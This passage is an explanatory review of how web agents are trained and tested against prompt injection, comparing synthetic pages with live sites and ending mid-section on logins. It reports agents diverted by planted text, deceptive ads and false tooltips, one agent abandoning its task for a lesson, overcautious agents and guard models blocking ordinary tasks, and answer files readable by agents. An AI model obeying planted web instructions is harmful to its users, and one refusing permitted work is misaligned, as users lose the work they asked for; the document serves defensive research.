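# Synthetic training pages and live websites: does resistance to prompt injection carry over?

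## What the realism gap is and how to measure it

A web agent is a program, built around a large language model, that operates a web browser for a person, reading pages, clicking and typing to complete a task. Strangers write much of the text on those pages, and some of them use it for prompt injection, which means placing an instruction in content that an agent reads to divert it from its user's request. Developers train agents to ignore such instructions, mostly on pages built for the purpose, which range from filled-in templates to working imitations of real sites. The agents are then used on live sites, which are public websites whose owners can change them at any time. The realism gap is the difference between how an agent (or a program that detects injections) behaves on training pages and how it behaves on live sites.

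### How a web agent works

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *WebArena*, set out a loop that later test suites reuse. They built a shop, a forum, a code-hosting site and a content management system, ran all of them on their own machines, and had agents work through them like this:

1. The user makes a request in ordinary language, for instance to find the ergonomic chair with the best rating.
2. The browser hands the current page to the model, along with its address. The page can arrive as a screenshot, as HTML (the code behind the page) or as an accessibility tree, a text outline that *VisualWebArena* (2024) describes as a simplified view of the page for assistive technologies such as screen readers. The outline gives each element's role and text, and a number to refer to it by. An example in *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025), taken from a shop's control panel, lists a button labelled "Reload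 Data" as element 14.
3. The model answers with one action, such as a click, some typing, a scroll or a new address. If the "Add to Cart" button has the number 1582, the action "click [1582]" presses it.
4. The site returns a new page, and the loop begins again. It ends when the model issues a stop action or, as *From Noisy Traces to Root Causes* (2026) notes in its account of the same agent, uses up its allowance of steps.

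An injection enters at step 2. *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025), a test of web agents' resistance to injection, gives a harmless standard example in which an applicant adds the phrase "hire this candidate" to a CV. A recruiter who asks an agent to compare applicants wants it to read that CV closely, so the agent reads the added phrase along with the rest.

The agent can't protect itself by ignoring the page because, as Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) point out in *AdvSim2Real*, the page also holds the values and controls that the task requires. An agent updating a customer record has to get the new address and find the save button. Providers need what the paper calls "task-preserving robustness", meaning that the agent finishes the authorised task despite competing instructions, as long as the task is still possible.

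### Why trainers avoid live sites

Training on live sites would remove the realism gap, but few people do it. *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (Chae, Park and Ritter, 2026) gives the main reasons. An agent that learns by trial and error can interfere with other users or break a platform's rules, and CAPTCHAs and other bot protection may stop it before it learns much. Some mistakes are also permanent, such as confirming a purchase, an example from *WebForge* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026), and trainers cannot reset a public shop for the next attempt. Injection training also requires someone to plant hostile text, and on a public forum other people's agents would read it too. Evtimov and colleagues ran their test in a closed environment to avoid affecting real users.

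Success is also harder to score on live websites. If the trainer runs the site, a program can check the database to see whether the order exists. On somebody else's site, the trainer usually has to infer success from screenshots, often with a second language model as judge. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) built a judge that agreed with human raters about 85% of the time, which they report as substantially better than earlier methods. They also checked 650 tasks from Mind2Web, an older collection recorded on real websites, and found that 47% were invalid or had outdated reference solutions. Live websites therefore provide a poor training signal, because the judge is wrong roughly one time in seven and the tasks keep expiring.

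Some groups train on live sites. One such effort is WebGym, whose unstable training *Weblica* (2026) attributes to timeouts and bot detection. *SynthAgent* (2025) notes that copyright and privacy also restrict the release of data made from live sites. According to *WebHarbor* (2026), live-web benchmarks largely omit logins and lasting changes to a site's state. This omission matters for security because an agent logged in to someone's account is the one an attacker would most like to redirect.

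So trainers build substitutes for live websites. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) surveyed the field in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*. They found established ways to check that an environment works correctly, but judged that how faithfully environments reproduce the real thing is under-researched.

### The page, the attack and the task

If an agent resists injections in training but falls for one on a live site, the cause may be the page's clutter and unfamiliar layout, a better-written injection, or a harder request from the user. Researchers can attribute the failure to the page only if they keep the attack and the task the same in both settings.

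Changing only the attack can greatly change how often it succeeds. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) reports a test of seven agents on 1,024 tasks, first with fixed injections and then with an attacker that could revise its text over up to 64 attempts per task. The fixed injections succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks, depending on the agent, and the revised ones on 30.66% to 95.41%. If an agent were trained on synthetic pages with fixed injections and then tested on live sites with an adaptive attacker, the measured gap would be very large, and most of it might come from the change in attack rather than from the realism of the pages.

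The choice of tasks also affects how well an agent appears to perform. Evtimov and colleagues ran an agent based on GPT-4o on two self-hosted sites, a GitLab clone and a Reddit-like forum. It completed 19% of the original WebArena tasks there with no attacker present, and 82% of their own, deliberately easy tasks while under attack. Because the tasks differed in difficulty, comparing these two figures can't show whether injections help or hurt performance.

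Yuan and colleagues argue that controlled test sites are too clean, without pop-ups, cookie dialogs or network delays, and therefore overstate how robust agents are. Their claim is about robustness in general. Whether these sites also overstate resistance to prompt injection is a separate empirical question that requires measurement.

### Robustness gain and transfer

The attack success rate is the share of attacked runs in which the attacker's goal is reached. For any one type of page, the robustness gain from training is a subtraction:

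gain = attack success rate before training − attack success rate after training

Transfer compares the gain on live sites with the gain on synthetic pages:

transfer = live gain ÷ synthetic gain

Here is an example with invented numbers.

| Page type (invented figures) | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic pages | 40% | 4% | 36 points |
| Live sites | 30% | 12% | 18 points |

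The transfer is 18 ÷ 36 = 0.5, so half the gain carries over to live sites. A value of zero would mean that the training had no effect on live sites, and a negative value would mean that it reduced resistance there.

The formula needs four measurements, and the live rate before training is the easiest to skip. Without it, a live rate of 12% after training can't be interpreted, because the rate might have been 12% before training too. The starting rates also limit the result. In the example, the live gain can't exceed 30 points, so even perfect live resistance would give a transfer of 0.83. Proportional reductions give a different figure. Training removed 90% of successful attacks on synthetic pages and 60% on live ones, a ratio of two thirds. Either method is valid, but a comparison between studies has to use the same one for each.

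Small samples are a bigger problem than the choice of formula. If each live rate in the example came from 100 independent runs, the 18-point gain would have a 95% margin of error of about ±11 points. The true live gain could then plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 29 points, and the transfer from about 0.2 to 0.8, before allowing for error in the synthetic figures. Researchers may be tempted to use samples of this size because live runs are slow and need supervision.

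The ratio also doesn't show that live attacks in the example still succeed three times as often as synthetic ones after training, which is the number a user would care about most.

### Why attack success needs task completion beside it

An agent that can't operate a page can't be hijacked on it very effectively either, so studies usually report task completion alongside the attack success rate. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), for example, reports the attack success rate and the share of user tasks the agent completes, with the latter measured once without injections and once with them. The share completed with injections present is the attacked completion.

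WASP shows why attack success needs more than one measure. Evtimov and colleagues combined 21 attacker goals, such as deleting a project or changing an account's email address, with two simple user requests per site and two styles of injection, which gave 84 cases for each agent. The attacker could do nothing on the site except post ordinary content (an issue, a post, a comment). They scored partial and full success separately. An attack partly succeeded if the agent left the user's task for the attacker's, as judged by a language model that read the agent's reasoning and actions. It fully succeeded only if the final state of the environment matched the attacker's goal, as checked by a fixed rule.

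Across the agents, attacks partly succeeded in 16% to 86% of cases and fully succeeded in 0% to 17%. The table shows how much these two rates can differ in four of the configurations. "Instruction hierarchy" means the model was trained to rank a user's instructions above text returned by tools, including web pages.

| Agent in WASP | Partial success | Full success | Attacked completion |
|---|---|---|---|
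| OpenAI o1, instruction hierarchy | 85.7% | 16.7% | 70.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no added defence | 53.6% | 3.6% | 60.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini, instruction hierarchy | 53.6% | 0.0% | 29.8% |
| GPT-4o, warning in its system prompt | 16.7% | 0.0% | 86.9% |

If only fully successful attacks count, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o both get perfect scores. But attacks diverted GPT-4o-mini in more than half of the cases, and it finished fewer than a third of its users' requests, so it was safe mainly because it struggled to complete tasks. When the researchers labelled the steps of one GPT-4o configuration by hand, they found that it began to follow the attacker in nearly half of the cases, then often clicked on something irrelevant or drifted back to the original task. They call this "security through incompetence" and warn that hijacking may become more effective as agents improve.

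These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the exact rates are out of date. The distinction between diverting an agent and completing an attack is still useful, but easy to lose. *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026), for example, quotes WASP's 16% to 86% as attack success rates, although they count diversions rather than completed attacks. A newer benchmark, *ANGLER* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), records whether an agent clicks on the planted bait separately from whether the attacker's goal still holds when the run ends. Across eight agents, its adaptive attacker reached its goal in 20.36% of runs, while the agents' success on their users' tasks fell from 61.9% without attacks to 44.4% with them, so the attack success rate doesn't capture all the harm to users.

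Incompetence can distort transfer in particular. If an agent gets stuck at the cookie banner of every live site, its live attack success rate is 0% both before and after training. Its live gain and transfer are therefore zero, whatever it has learned about injections. If the same training also teaches it to dismiss the banner, it may reach the planted text for the first time, and its live attack success rate may rise.

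An agent can also have a low attack success rate because it is too cautious. In *Conartist* (2026), an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5.5 that tended to refuse suspicious screens completed only 41.67% of its tasks overall, and none under the most explicit attacks. *CT0* (2026) reports a similar drop in completed tasks with a guard model, a separate model that inspects content and flags injections before the agent acts. In a test on tool-using agents, one guard cut successful attacks from 16 to 4 out of 64, but it also cut completed ordinary tasks from 23 to 13 out of 32.

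Some studies, including the one by Hashmi and colleagues, instead report task completion but not attacker success. The subtraction still works with the order reversed (task completion under attack after training minus the same measure before), but the result mixes resistance to injection with general skill. Also measuring completion without attacks on the same tasks helps to separate the two.

### Measures for detectors

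Guard models and other detectors need different measures, because they sort pages instead of acting on them. *WAInjectBench* (2025), which describes itself as the first benchmark study of injection detection for web agents, is one of several tests of this kind. Three measures recur:

- Recall is the share of injected pages that the detector flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged pages that really contain an injection.
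- The false positive rate is the share of clean pages that the detector flags by mistake.

Precision depends on how common injections are, so it can change between synthetic and live pages even if the detector is equally good at telling injected pages from clean ones. For example, a hypothetical detector with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%, tested on 500 injected and 500 clean pages, would raise 450 correct alarms and 25 false ones, for a precision of about 95%. On 10,000 pages of ordinary browsing, of which 10 contain an injection, the same detector would raise 9 correct alarms and about 500 false ones, for a precision below 2%. Recall and the false positive rate don't depend on the proportion of injected pages, so a change in either between synthetic and live pages is better evidence of a realism gap.

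A false positive rate that looks small per page can still make an agent unusable. If each false alarm stops the agent, and alarms on different pages are independent, a rate of 5% per page will interrupt about 64% of harmless tasks that span 20 pages.

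## How the training pages are built and what their builders leave out

Substitutes for live sites have to be easy to reset and score because training takes a huge number of attempts. In *CUA-GYM*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) train agents by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and a program rewards the attempts that work. A full run has 1,000 rounds, each with 128 tasks and 16 scored attempts per task, for a total of about two million attempts. Nobody could restore a public website that many times, or pay people to judge the results.

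Builders solve this in five ways, which differ in where the page's content comes from and what produces the next page when the agent clicks.

### Templated pages

A templated page is fixed, hand-written HTML with slots that a program fills. Suppose a trainer wants an agent to practise choosing flights, and writes a page with a table of five rows and a "Book" button in each. For every attempt, the program does the following:

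1. It draws cities, times and prices from lists and writes them into the table.
2. It builds the user's request from the same values, such as "Book the cheapest flight to Oslo".
3. It notes which button is correct.
4. It gives a reward of 1 if the agent presses that button and 0 otherwise.

The scoring is exact because the program that filled in the page already has the answer. Adding prompt injection takes one more slot, such as a traveller's comment under the table. The program puts ordinary text there on some pages and a planted instruction on others, then checks whether the agent followed the instruction.

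The classic example of synthetic training pages is MiniWoB, first released in 2017. OpenEnv's *BrowserGym Environment Server* describes the extended version, MiniWoB++, as more than 100 synthetic tasks, such as clicking a button, filling out a form or choosing from a drop-down list, each on a simple page. It presents these tasks as material for training and keeps realistic websites for evaluation, so anyone who follows that plan trains agents on less realistic pages than the ones used to evaluate them.

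Templates usually leave out menus, advertisements and most third-party text, and the parts they include repeat from page to page. An agent that sees planted text only in the comment slot could learn to distrust that slot without getting better at resisting the same text in a product description. Wang and colleagues limit a related kind of repetition, in the wording of their tasks, by using each instruction template at most three times per application.

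### Generated sites

A language model can write the whole site instead. This gives far more variety than a template, but the code may not work, so much of the effort goes into checking it.

For *WebFactory*, Fan, Shi and colleagues (2026) built ten families of sites this way, covering shopping, travel, job hunting, communication and office work. All the content sits in fixed data files. They extracted a map of each site from its code and data. The map records which pages link to which, what a visitor can do on each page, and the usual routes, such as from a product list to a product to the cart. They then had a language model write tasks using the map and the data, so that it wouldn't ask for pages or facts that don't exist. When the model had both the map and the data, 86.3% of its tasks could be carried out, compared with 31.3% when it had neither.

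A strong existing agent then performs the tasks, and filters keep the recordings that replay correctly and pass through the required pages. The agent in training receives rewards for matching these recordings step by step. A click counts if it lands inside the right element, and typed text counts if it overlaps enough with the reference text. An action of the wrong type receives no reward for accuracy. This makes scoring automatic, but it can treat a sensible detour as a mistake.

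Fan and colleagues openly describe several things they remove, and present the removals as advantages. Each site starts already logged in, with a ready-made user profile, so the agent never deals with passwords or codes sent to a phone. They turn off CAPTCHAs and bot detection to isolate the agent's own abilities. The content changes only when someone releases a new version. For injection training, the ready-made login lets the agent work inside an account but gives it no practice in telling a genuine password request from a false one.

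WebForge, the system by Yuan and colleagues, puts some of the web's nuisances back. It generates tests, and its builders leave training data to future work, but the same procedure could produce either. Four programs based on language models work in sequence:

1. The planner drafts a task and a site. One model writes a varied first draft, and a second checks its logic and rewrites at least 30% to 50% of it.
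2. The generator studies real websites for their design, collects real images and text, and writes the pages. The visitor's browser stores the shopping cart and form entries, so the site needs no server.
3. The refiner repairs faults and adds pop-ups, cookie notices and delays.
4. The validator opens the site in a real browser and tries to finish the task within 50 actions.

Yuan and colleagues follow one site through this process, a fictional wedding-venue business. The user wants a date in May, preferably a Saturday, that falls in a cheaper price band while the white roses are in bloom. The agent has to read the price bands and bloom times off charts and then book for 80 guests. The generator looked at three real wedding sites and produced eight pages. The refiner added ten more, mostly as destinations for links such as "Blog" and "Careers". It also added a cookie banner that appears one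 second after a page loads and an advertisement for a private tour that appears after a random delay of 5 to 15 seconds. The validator ran into the advertisement at its second step and had to close it before searching. It finished the booking in 24 steps.

The validator passed 934 of 1,260 generated tasks, or 74.1%. It passed 88.9% of tasks about finding information but only 63.9% of consumer transactions. Discarding broken tasks is reasonable, but it leaves a smaller share of purchases and bookings, where an injection could cost the user money.

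Repairs can also remove features that real sites have. The generator had used the browser's built-in alert boxes to report errors such as a missing name. These boxes can stop an automated agent from reading or using the page, so the refiner replaced them with red text under the form field. Real sites still use alert boxes, and an agent trained only on the repaired version would not have seen one.

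WebForge scores the final result. In the wedding task, a correct booking returns a particular confirmation code, and common mistakes return different codes that look equally valid. A language model compares the agent's answer with the stored one, which is much simpler than judging a whole run. The stored answers are encoded in Base64, which can be reversed without a key, although Yuan and colleagues describe them as encrypted. An agent that could open the data file could therefore read the answers.

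The builders also list what their sites lack. The pages run without a server, so there are no real database queries. Each site has tens to hundreds of products, while a large shop has millions. The sites can't reproduce prices that change by the second, several people editing one document, or records that persist on a server. They also have no other users, which matters for injection because nobody can post a hostile comment while the agent is working, so the trainer has to write it into the files beforehand.

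Other generators use different checks. InfiniteWeb, for example, relies on test-driven development, in which the tests for a feature come before its code.

### Cloned sites

A cloned site is a working imitation of a specific real site, under the trainer's control. The builder can install complete server software and fill it with data, or write a simpler copy that imitates only the original's visible behavior.

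WebArena takes the first route. Zhou and colleagues put each site in a Docker image, a package that contains the site's code, database, contents and everything else it needs to run. Starting the image produces a running copy called a container. If an agent deletes a post, the next agent to use that container would find the post missing, so the tester deletes the container and starts a new one from the original image. *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (2024) describes a routine that does this automatically between agents, so that one agent doesn't see profile text changed by another.

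This kind of site is useful for injection tests such as WASP because it runs real server software, which stores one user's comment in the database and shows it on the page to everyone else.

WebArena's sites don't exchange data with each other. Syros, Kerschbaumer and colleagues (2026), in *MUZZLE*, consider this a poor fit for security research because ordinary web use often involves moving from one service to another. A person may read an email, follow its link to a shop and sign in there with an account from a third company. The team therefore chose a different simulator, The Zoo. Like WebArena, it runs each application in its own container, but its containers share a network and can exchange data. *From the Wild Web to the Zoo*, the paper that introduces the simulator, lists email, identity management, shops, collaborative tools and web analytics among The Zoo's services. Researchers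 can inspect everything stored behind the pages and reset the whole system to the same starting point.

The Zoo also includes logins. The project's code page, *The Zoo*, by the developer bgrins, lists a mail server, a set of test users and a sign-in server that uses OAuth, the standard behind "sign in with" buttons. The databases return to their original state when their containers restart. The sites include a Git service, a team chat, a webmail program and three sites from VisualWebArena. According to Syros and colleagues, The Zoo cuts the size of the displayed content by up to 16 times, which makes large tests cheaper. It is still visibly a simulation because every address ends in ".zoo".

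CUA-Gym takes the second route and imitates applications from scratch. It offers 94 mock web applications, including imitations of Slack, Gmail, Amazon and Salesforce, alongside 16 desktop programs. Wang and colleagues chose the applications from occupational categories and data on software use. Three agents build each one:

1. A planning agent reads documentation and looks at screenshots of the real product, then writes a specification of its layout, data and features.
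2. A programming agent writes the application from the specification. The average result has about 6,100 lines of code.
3. A testing agent operates every button and field in a real browser, compares the behaviour with the specification and reports faults.

The second and third agents repeat their work until no serious faults remain. Applications that don't get there go to a person for review.

Resets here take much less work than in WebArena. A trainer can load any starting state into an application without changing its code, so the same mail program can open with an empty inbox, a few threads about a deadline, or a large backlog. A session number keeps parallel runs separate, so many agents can use one copy at once. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) uses a similar design for its self-hosted sites, with a cookie to separate users, but also lets its agents search the open web.

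A program scores each attempt using the application's list of what has changed since the start. If the task was to rename a chat channel, the program checks the list for the new name. A language model that both completed the task and wrote the scoring program could easily reward its own way of doing the task, so Wang and colleagues split the work between two agents. One prepares the starting state and a finished state, and the other writes the scoring program without seeing how the first agent did the task. A task passes only if the program gives 0 to the starting state and 1 to the finished one. Further filters removed more than 4,000 of the tasks that passed.

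As Wang and colleagues point out, the program checks only the final state of an attempt, so it can't distinguish a clean edit from a destructive sequence that leads to the same result. The comparison also ignores some fields that change when a user views something. If planted text led an agent to open a private conversation, and the agent then finished its real task, it might still receive full marks. A trainer who wanted to teach resistance would need to add a check for such actions.

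Wang and colleagues state three deliberate differences between their mock applications and the real ones:

- They removed authentication. There is no sign-in page, no OAuth and no single sign-on (one login for several services).
- All data is local to the session, and the builders make it up in advance.
- Changes inside the application replace outgoing network calls.

Some features of the real products depend on what these three changes remove. The builders' examples are real-time push notifications, sharing between accounts and payment processing. They replace each one with a stub, a stand-in that always responds in the same way, so that a program can still check the task.

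The builders say their simulation also leaves out third-party integrations, network delays, rate limits and rare server failures. The Slack imitation doesn't show who is online and has no administrator policies for the workspace. In the public release, the builders avoid trademark problems by replacing product names with generic ones, leaving out logos, using neutral colours and writing their own text.

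CUA-Gym is meant to teach ordinary computer skills, and for that purpose it is reasonable to leave out notifications, shared files and third-party integrations. The omissions matter more for prompt injection, because hostile text can reach an agent through all three. A trainer can still place such text in the starting data, but it will then be present from the first step, whereas on a live site it can arrive partway through a task.

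Builders of clones have to decide how much of a site to copy. *WebHarbor* copies the parts that its chosen tasks need and adds more when new tasks expose a gap. This keeps the work manageable, but an agent that leaves the expected route will run out of pages and features sooner than it would on the original site. Clones also don't update when the original sites change. *TimeWarp* (2026) therefore puts several interchangeable front ends on the same underlying site, each corresponding to a different version of the web. This allows researchers to study layout drift (changes over time in a site's structure, labels or appearance) under controlled conditions, but only for designs that someone has already built.

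### Captured pages

A captured page is the saved HTML or screenshot of a real page, no longer connected to its server. Capturing pages is the most direct way to get real content. Saved HTML preserves the original wording, the nesting of elements, the awkward labels and the leftover code that a generator might clean up. A screenshot preserves what a visitor saw, but loses the text structure and anything below the edge of the image.

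A saved page no longer works as a website. Its search box can't return results without the server. Many pages load comments or more products only when the visitor scrolls, and those parts will be missing unless they loaded before the page was saved. Scripts saved with the page may fail because they request data from an address that no longer responds to them. A page saved from inside someone's account can show a logged-in view, but the agent can't log in, change a setting or place an order.

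Mind2Web contains 2,350 tasks from 137 real websites. According to Yuan and colleagues, it shows the agent saved pages and scores each predicted action separately. The recording supplies the next page, whatever the agent chose. This makes scoring simple and repeatable, but an agent that picks a different valid route gets no credit, and one that makes a wrong click never has to deal with the results.

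Data recorded from real pages can also lack their clutter. According to Yuan and colleagues, Mind2Web's recording rules excluded pop-ups and CAPTCHAs. Someone who wanted a clean record of how people complete tasks would naturally close the cookie notice first, which would leave it out of the data.

To use a captured page for injection training, the trainer adds the malicious text to the saved file. The agent's next action then shows whether the text diverted it, which WASP counts as partial success. It is harder to tell whether the attack would have fully succeeded, because there is no working site on which to complete it. Syros and colleagues make a related criticism of Mind2Web, saying that it covers a wide range of tasks but gives researchers little control over the state of a site or over hostile changes to it.

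This is less of a problem for guard models. A page that doesn't respond to clicks can still test them well, as long as the capture includes everything the guard would see in use.

### Web world models

A web world model replaces the site with a prediction. Its builders collect records of browsing, each made up of a page, an action and the page that followed. They train a language model on these records until it can write a plausible next page for an action it hasn't seen before. WebWorld is a model of this kind. In outline:

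predicted next page = model(current page, action, earlier steps)

The world model normally predicts a page as text, such as an accessibility tree, because that is much shorter than the page's full code. The agent reads the text and chooses another action, and the world model then writes the next page. No site is running, so the trainer doesn't have to get past bot protection or have an account, and can reset by going back to the saved text of an earlier page.

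If the agent clicks "Add to cart" on a page selling a lamp for €40, a real shop would look up the lamp and the cart in its database and calculate the total. The world model has no database, so it generates what a cart page would probably contain. It may well get the lamp and the price right but add a delivery charge because most carts have one.

Predictions of this kind can go wrong. The lamp's price may change to €45 two pages later, because nothing forces the model to keep its facts consistent. The model may accept an expired discount code if most of the codes in its training records worked. Unusual events, such as a failed payment or a badly placed banner, may be so rare in the records that the model seldom produces them. Errors also accumulate from page to page, so even a low error rate per page can spoil most long runs.

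Prompt injection is harder to simulate with a world model than with the other sources of pages, because the world model is itself a language model and reads the planted text too. It might drop the text from the next page, reword it into something harmless, or follow it and predict a page that fits the attacker's instruction. A trainer could avoid the first two problems by having ordinary code insert the text after each prediction, but would still need a way to tell whether an attack had worked. If the agent tries to forward a private email, the world model can write "Message sent", but there is no outbox to check, so the trainer has to rely on the prediction or on another model's assessment of it.

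### Which omissions are necessary

Some features are missing for practical reasons. Wang and colleagues say that authentication, rate limits and states that can't be reproduced make real websites unsuitable for reinforcement learning, and their three omissions remove those obstacles. Without logins, thousands of sessions can start without an account for each. If all the data is local, one agent can't spoil another's run. If no network call leaves the application, the same action gives the same result each time, so a program can reliably check the final state.

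But builders leave out some features to save time or computing power, even though they could include them and still reset the site and score the agent. WebForge has cookie banners and pop-ups and can still check the agent's answer against a stored one. The Zoo has a sign-in server and still resets. Leaving these features out may be the right decision for teaching ordinary skills, and the saving can be large. Yuan and colleagues cite one hand-built test set, TheAgentCompany, that took about 3,000 hours of human work for 175 tasks.

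Layout drift conflicts with the purpose of a controlled site, because a page can't change without warning and also return to an identical state for every attempt. Trainers can rotate through several fixed designs, but these won't include a live site's next redesign, which didn't exist when they built the training pages. They can also script users and attackers, but they can't know in advance who will turn up on a live site or how those people will behave.

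The table compares the five sources. "D" marks what the builders document themselves, including in papers about their own systems. "I" marks an inference from the design or from another group's description. Where systems of the same kind differ, the cell names them.

| Feature | Templated pages | Generated sites | Cloned sites | Captured pages | Web world models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic scripts | Few, on simple pages (I) | Run in the browser; no server in WebForge (D) | Full server software in WebArena; no outgoing calls in CUA-Gym (D) | Often fail without the server (I) | None run; the model predicts their effects (I) |
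| Clutter | Only what the author writes in (I) | Removed in WebFactory, added in WebForge (D) | Little in WebArena (I) | Kept, if present when saved (I) | Common kinds likely, rare kinds often lost (I) |
| Logins | Usually none (I) | Skipped in WebFactory; simple imitations possible in WebForge (D) | Removed in CUA-Gym, present in The Zoo (D) | A logged-in view at most (I) | Predicted, with no real account (I) |
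| Pop-ups | Only if the template has them (I) | Added in WebForge (D) | Absent from WebArena (I) | Excluded from Mind2Web (I) | Only if the model predicts them (I) |
| Layout drift | None until someone edits the template (I) | None within a version of WebFactory (D) | None within a WebArena image (I); several designs in TimeWarp (D) | Frozen on the day of capture (I) | Layout may vary, but doesn't follow the real site (I) |
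| Cost | Low per page, some human work per template (I) | No human annotation in WebForge, but 26% of tasks discarded (D) | High for hand-built sites (I); agents do most of the work in CUA-Gym (D) | Low to save, higher to label (I) | High to train, then one model call per page (I) |
| Certainty of scoring | Exact (I) | High; answers fixed in advance (D) | High; programs check the final state (D) | Exact for single actions, weak for whole tasks (I) | Low; no stored state to check (I) |

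## Tests that change one feature of the page at a time

Training pages usually lack several features of live sites, so comparing the two can't show which missing feature affects resistance to prompt injection. A controlled test changes only one feature of the page and runs the agent on both versions, with and without an attack. The runs without an attack show how much the feature disrupts ordinary work.

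Most of the tests below measure task success without an attack, so any conclusion from them about resistance to injection is a hypothesis. The evidence on pop-ups is more direct, because a pop-up can carry the attack.

### Dynamic scripts

Scripts on a live page often load comments, rebuild menus and replace buttons while the agent is still choosing its next action. In *WebSP-Eval*, Ramesh, Nayak and colleagues tested agents on the security and privacy settings of 28 live sites. They planned to record the setup clicks once with the recorder in Chrome's developer tools and replay them before every run. The replay failed on sites such as Grammarly because scripts kept regenerating the page and the recorder could no longer find the same buttons. The team had to write a new recorder that renumbers the buttons and fields whenever the page changes.

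Training pages that are complete when they load could teach an agent to look for hostile text only once. On a live site, the agent might open a product page, find nothing suspicious and begin filling in the order form. Two seconds later a script adds the customer reviews, and one of them contains an injection. An agent trained only on injections that were present when the page loaded has had no practice at spotting one halfway through a form. A guard model that inspects only the first version of the page would miss the review.

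Error pages may give another opportunity to attackers, who can imitate them. Real error pages include instructions to reload, sign in again or come back later, and an agent has to follow some of these to finish its work. If error pages never appear in training, the agent can't learn which instructions are normal for them.

Kara, Faisal and Nath (2025), in *WAREX*, measured what faults do to task success. They put a proxy (a program that relays traffic) between the agent's browser and the site. The proxy can delay or replace any response on its way to the browser. Neither the site nor the agent's code has to change, so the same method works on controlled and live sites. They tested three faults:

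- For a network error, the proxy adds a ten-second delay and shows an error page in place of the normal content.
- For a server error, it returns the standard code 500, which means that something went wrong on the site's side.
- For a script delay, it holds back some of the page's scripts for ten seconds, so that buttons or images are missing or broken.

A person would usually reload the page in all three cases, and Kara and colleagues counted that as the right response for an agent. They used three test suites: WebArena, REAL (replicas of popular sites such as Amazon and Uber) and WebVoyager (tasks on 15 live sites). They tested a different agent on each suite, all running on GPT-4o. The table shows the share of tasks completed, including in runs where the agent was instructed to reload the page after an error.

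| Test suite | No fault | Network error | Network error, with refresh instruction | Server error | Server error, with refresh instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena, 660 tasks | 12.4% | 3.7% | 7.1% | 5.3% | 9.0% |
| REAL, 112 tasks | 17.0% | 4.5% | 3.6% | 7.1% | 8.9% |
| WebVoyager, 643 live tasks | 42.0% | 2.0% | 41.0% | 30.0% | 41.0% |

Without the extra instruction, the faults cut task success by more than half in five of the six comparisons. The exception was the live-site agent under server errors. Kara and colleagues attribute this to its software, which sends the agent to Google after an error so that it can continue from there. The agents often gave up early. On WebArena, the average run lasted 3.2 steps under network errors instead of 12.6. The agents used a 2024 model, and a current agent would probably succeed much more often even without faults.

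Unexpectedly, delaying five script responses per task made almost no difference on the live sites but had a larger effect on the controlled sites. Kara and colleagues explain that controlled sites load fewer scripts, so each delay affects a larger part of the page. If they are right, the same fault is harder to handle on a synthetic page than on a live one.

But the agents also used different software to operate the browser. The live-site agent ran on Selenium and the other two on Playwright. The Playwright agents did noticeably worse once delays passed 5 seconds, and the Selenium agent only after 30. A ten-second delay falls between these limits, so the software alone could account for the difference. Separating the two explanations would require running one agent, with the same software, on both kinds of site.

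These fault tests contained no injections. If someone added injections, the faults could easily make the agent look safer than it is. Suppose an agent normally reaches the planted text in 80% of runs and obeys it in 10% of those, for an attack success rate of 8%. If network errors reduce how often the agent reaches the text to 20% of runs, the attack success rate falls to 2%, although the agent still obeys the text in 10% of the runs where it reaches it.

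### Clutter

Live pages surround the useful text with menus, advertisements, recommendations and legal notices. Much of this harmless text is phrased as instructions, such as "Subscribe now" or "Sign in to continue".

Clutter can distract an agent even without an attacker. On the notification page of Moodle, a learning platform, Ramesh and colleagues found that the column headings disappear as the agent scrolls down, and that agents lost track of which column belonged to which setting. On Duolingo, a language-learning site, they asked for the profile to be made private. Gemini 2.5 Pro encountered an introductory French lesson, didn't find the button to close it, and started solving it. The model wrote in its reasoning that it had to do this before it could continue with the user's request. The lesson diverted the agent as a partly successful attack would, although nobody had planted it to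 mislead agents.

A sparse training page makes injections easy to spot. If the planted text is the only instruction on the page, an agent can get a perfect score by distrusting every instruction. On a live page, it would have to distrust dozens of them, including some that it needs. But clutter could also lower the attack success rate without making the agent more resistant, because the agent might overlook the injection, or the page might be so long that the software cuts off the part containing it.

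Ying, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *SecureWebArena*, measured resistance to several attacks that resemble clutter. They ran nine models on six controlled sites adapted from WebArena and VisualWebArena. For each page-based attack, every model had 30 tasks, five per site. An attack counted as successful if the final state of the site matched the attacker's goal. Three of the attacks are relevant here:

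- Deceptive advertisements that imitate the site's own buttons succeeded in 3% to 93% of tasks, depending on the model.
- Confusing visual elements, such as conflicting signals or faint warnings, succeeded in 23% to 50%.
- Planted text in the page's structure, such as a false tooltip, succeeded in 0% to 47%.

UI-TARS-1.5 and Aguvis, the two models with special training on screen interfaces, were each misled by only one of the 30 advertisements. This resistance didn't extend to confusing elements, which misled them in 30% and 50% of tasks.

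Ying and colleagues also compared the sites. They report that planted text worked surprisingly well against GPT-5 on Wikipedia, and suggest that the dense text overloaded the agent. It also worked very well on GitLab, which they attribute to the site's technical language. These explanations are plausible, but the comparison can't isolate the effect of clutter because the sites also differ in subject, layout and tasks. Each site had five tasks, so one extra success raises the rate for a model by 20 percentage points.

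A controlled test would start with one page and one injection, then add harmless material in stages: ordinary text, then advertisements, and finally sentences that sound like instructions. The injection would have to stay within the part of the page that the agent reads. Running the same tasks without the injection would show whether the agent had started to ignore harmless instructions too.

### Logins

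Signing in to a live site can involve a password, a code sent to a phone, a "sign in with Google" window or a fingerprint, and some sites sign people out after a period of inactivity. A signed-in agent can do things that matter to an attacker. The tasks set by Ramesh and colleagues include ending other login sessions, creating access tokens (keys that let a program use an account) and changing who can see a code repository.

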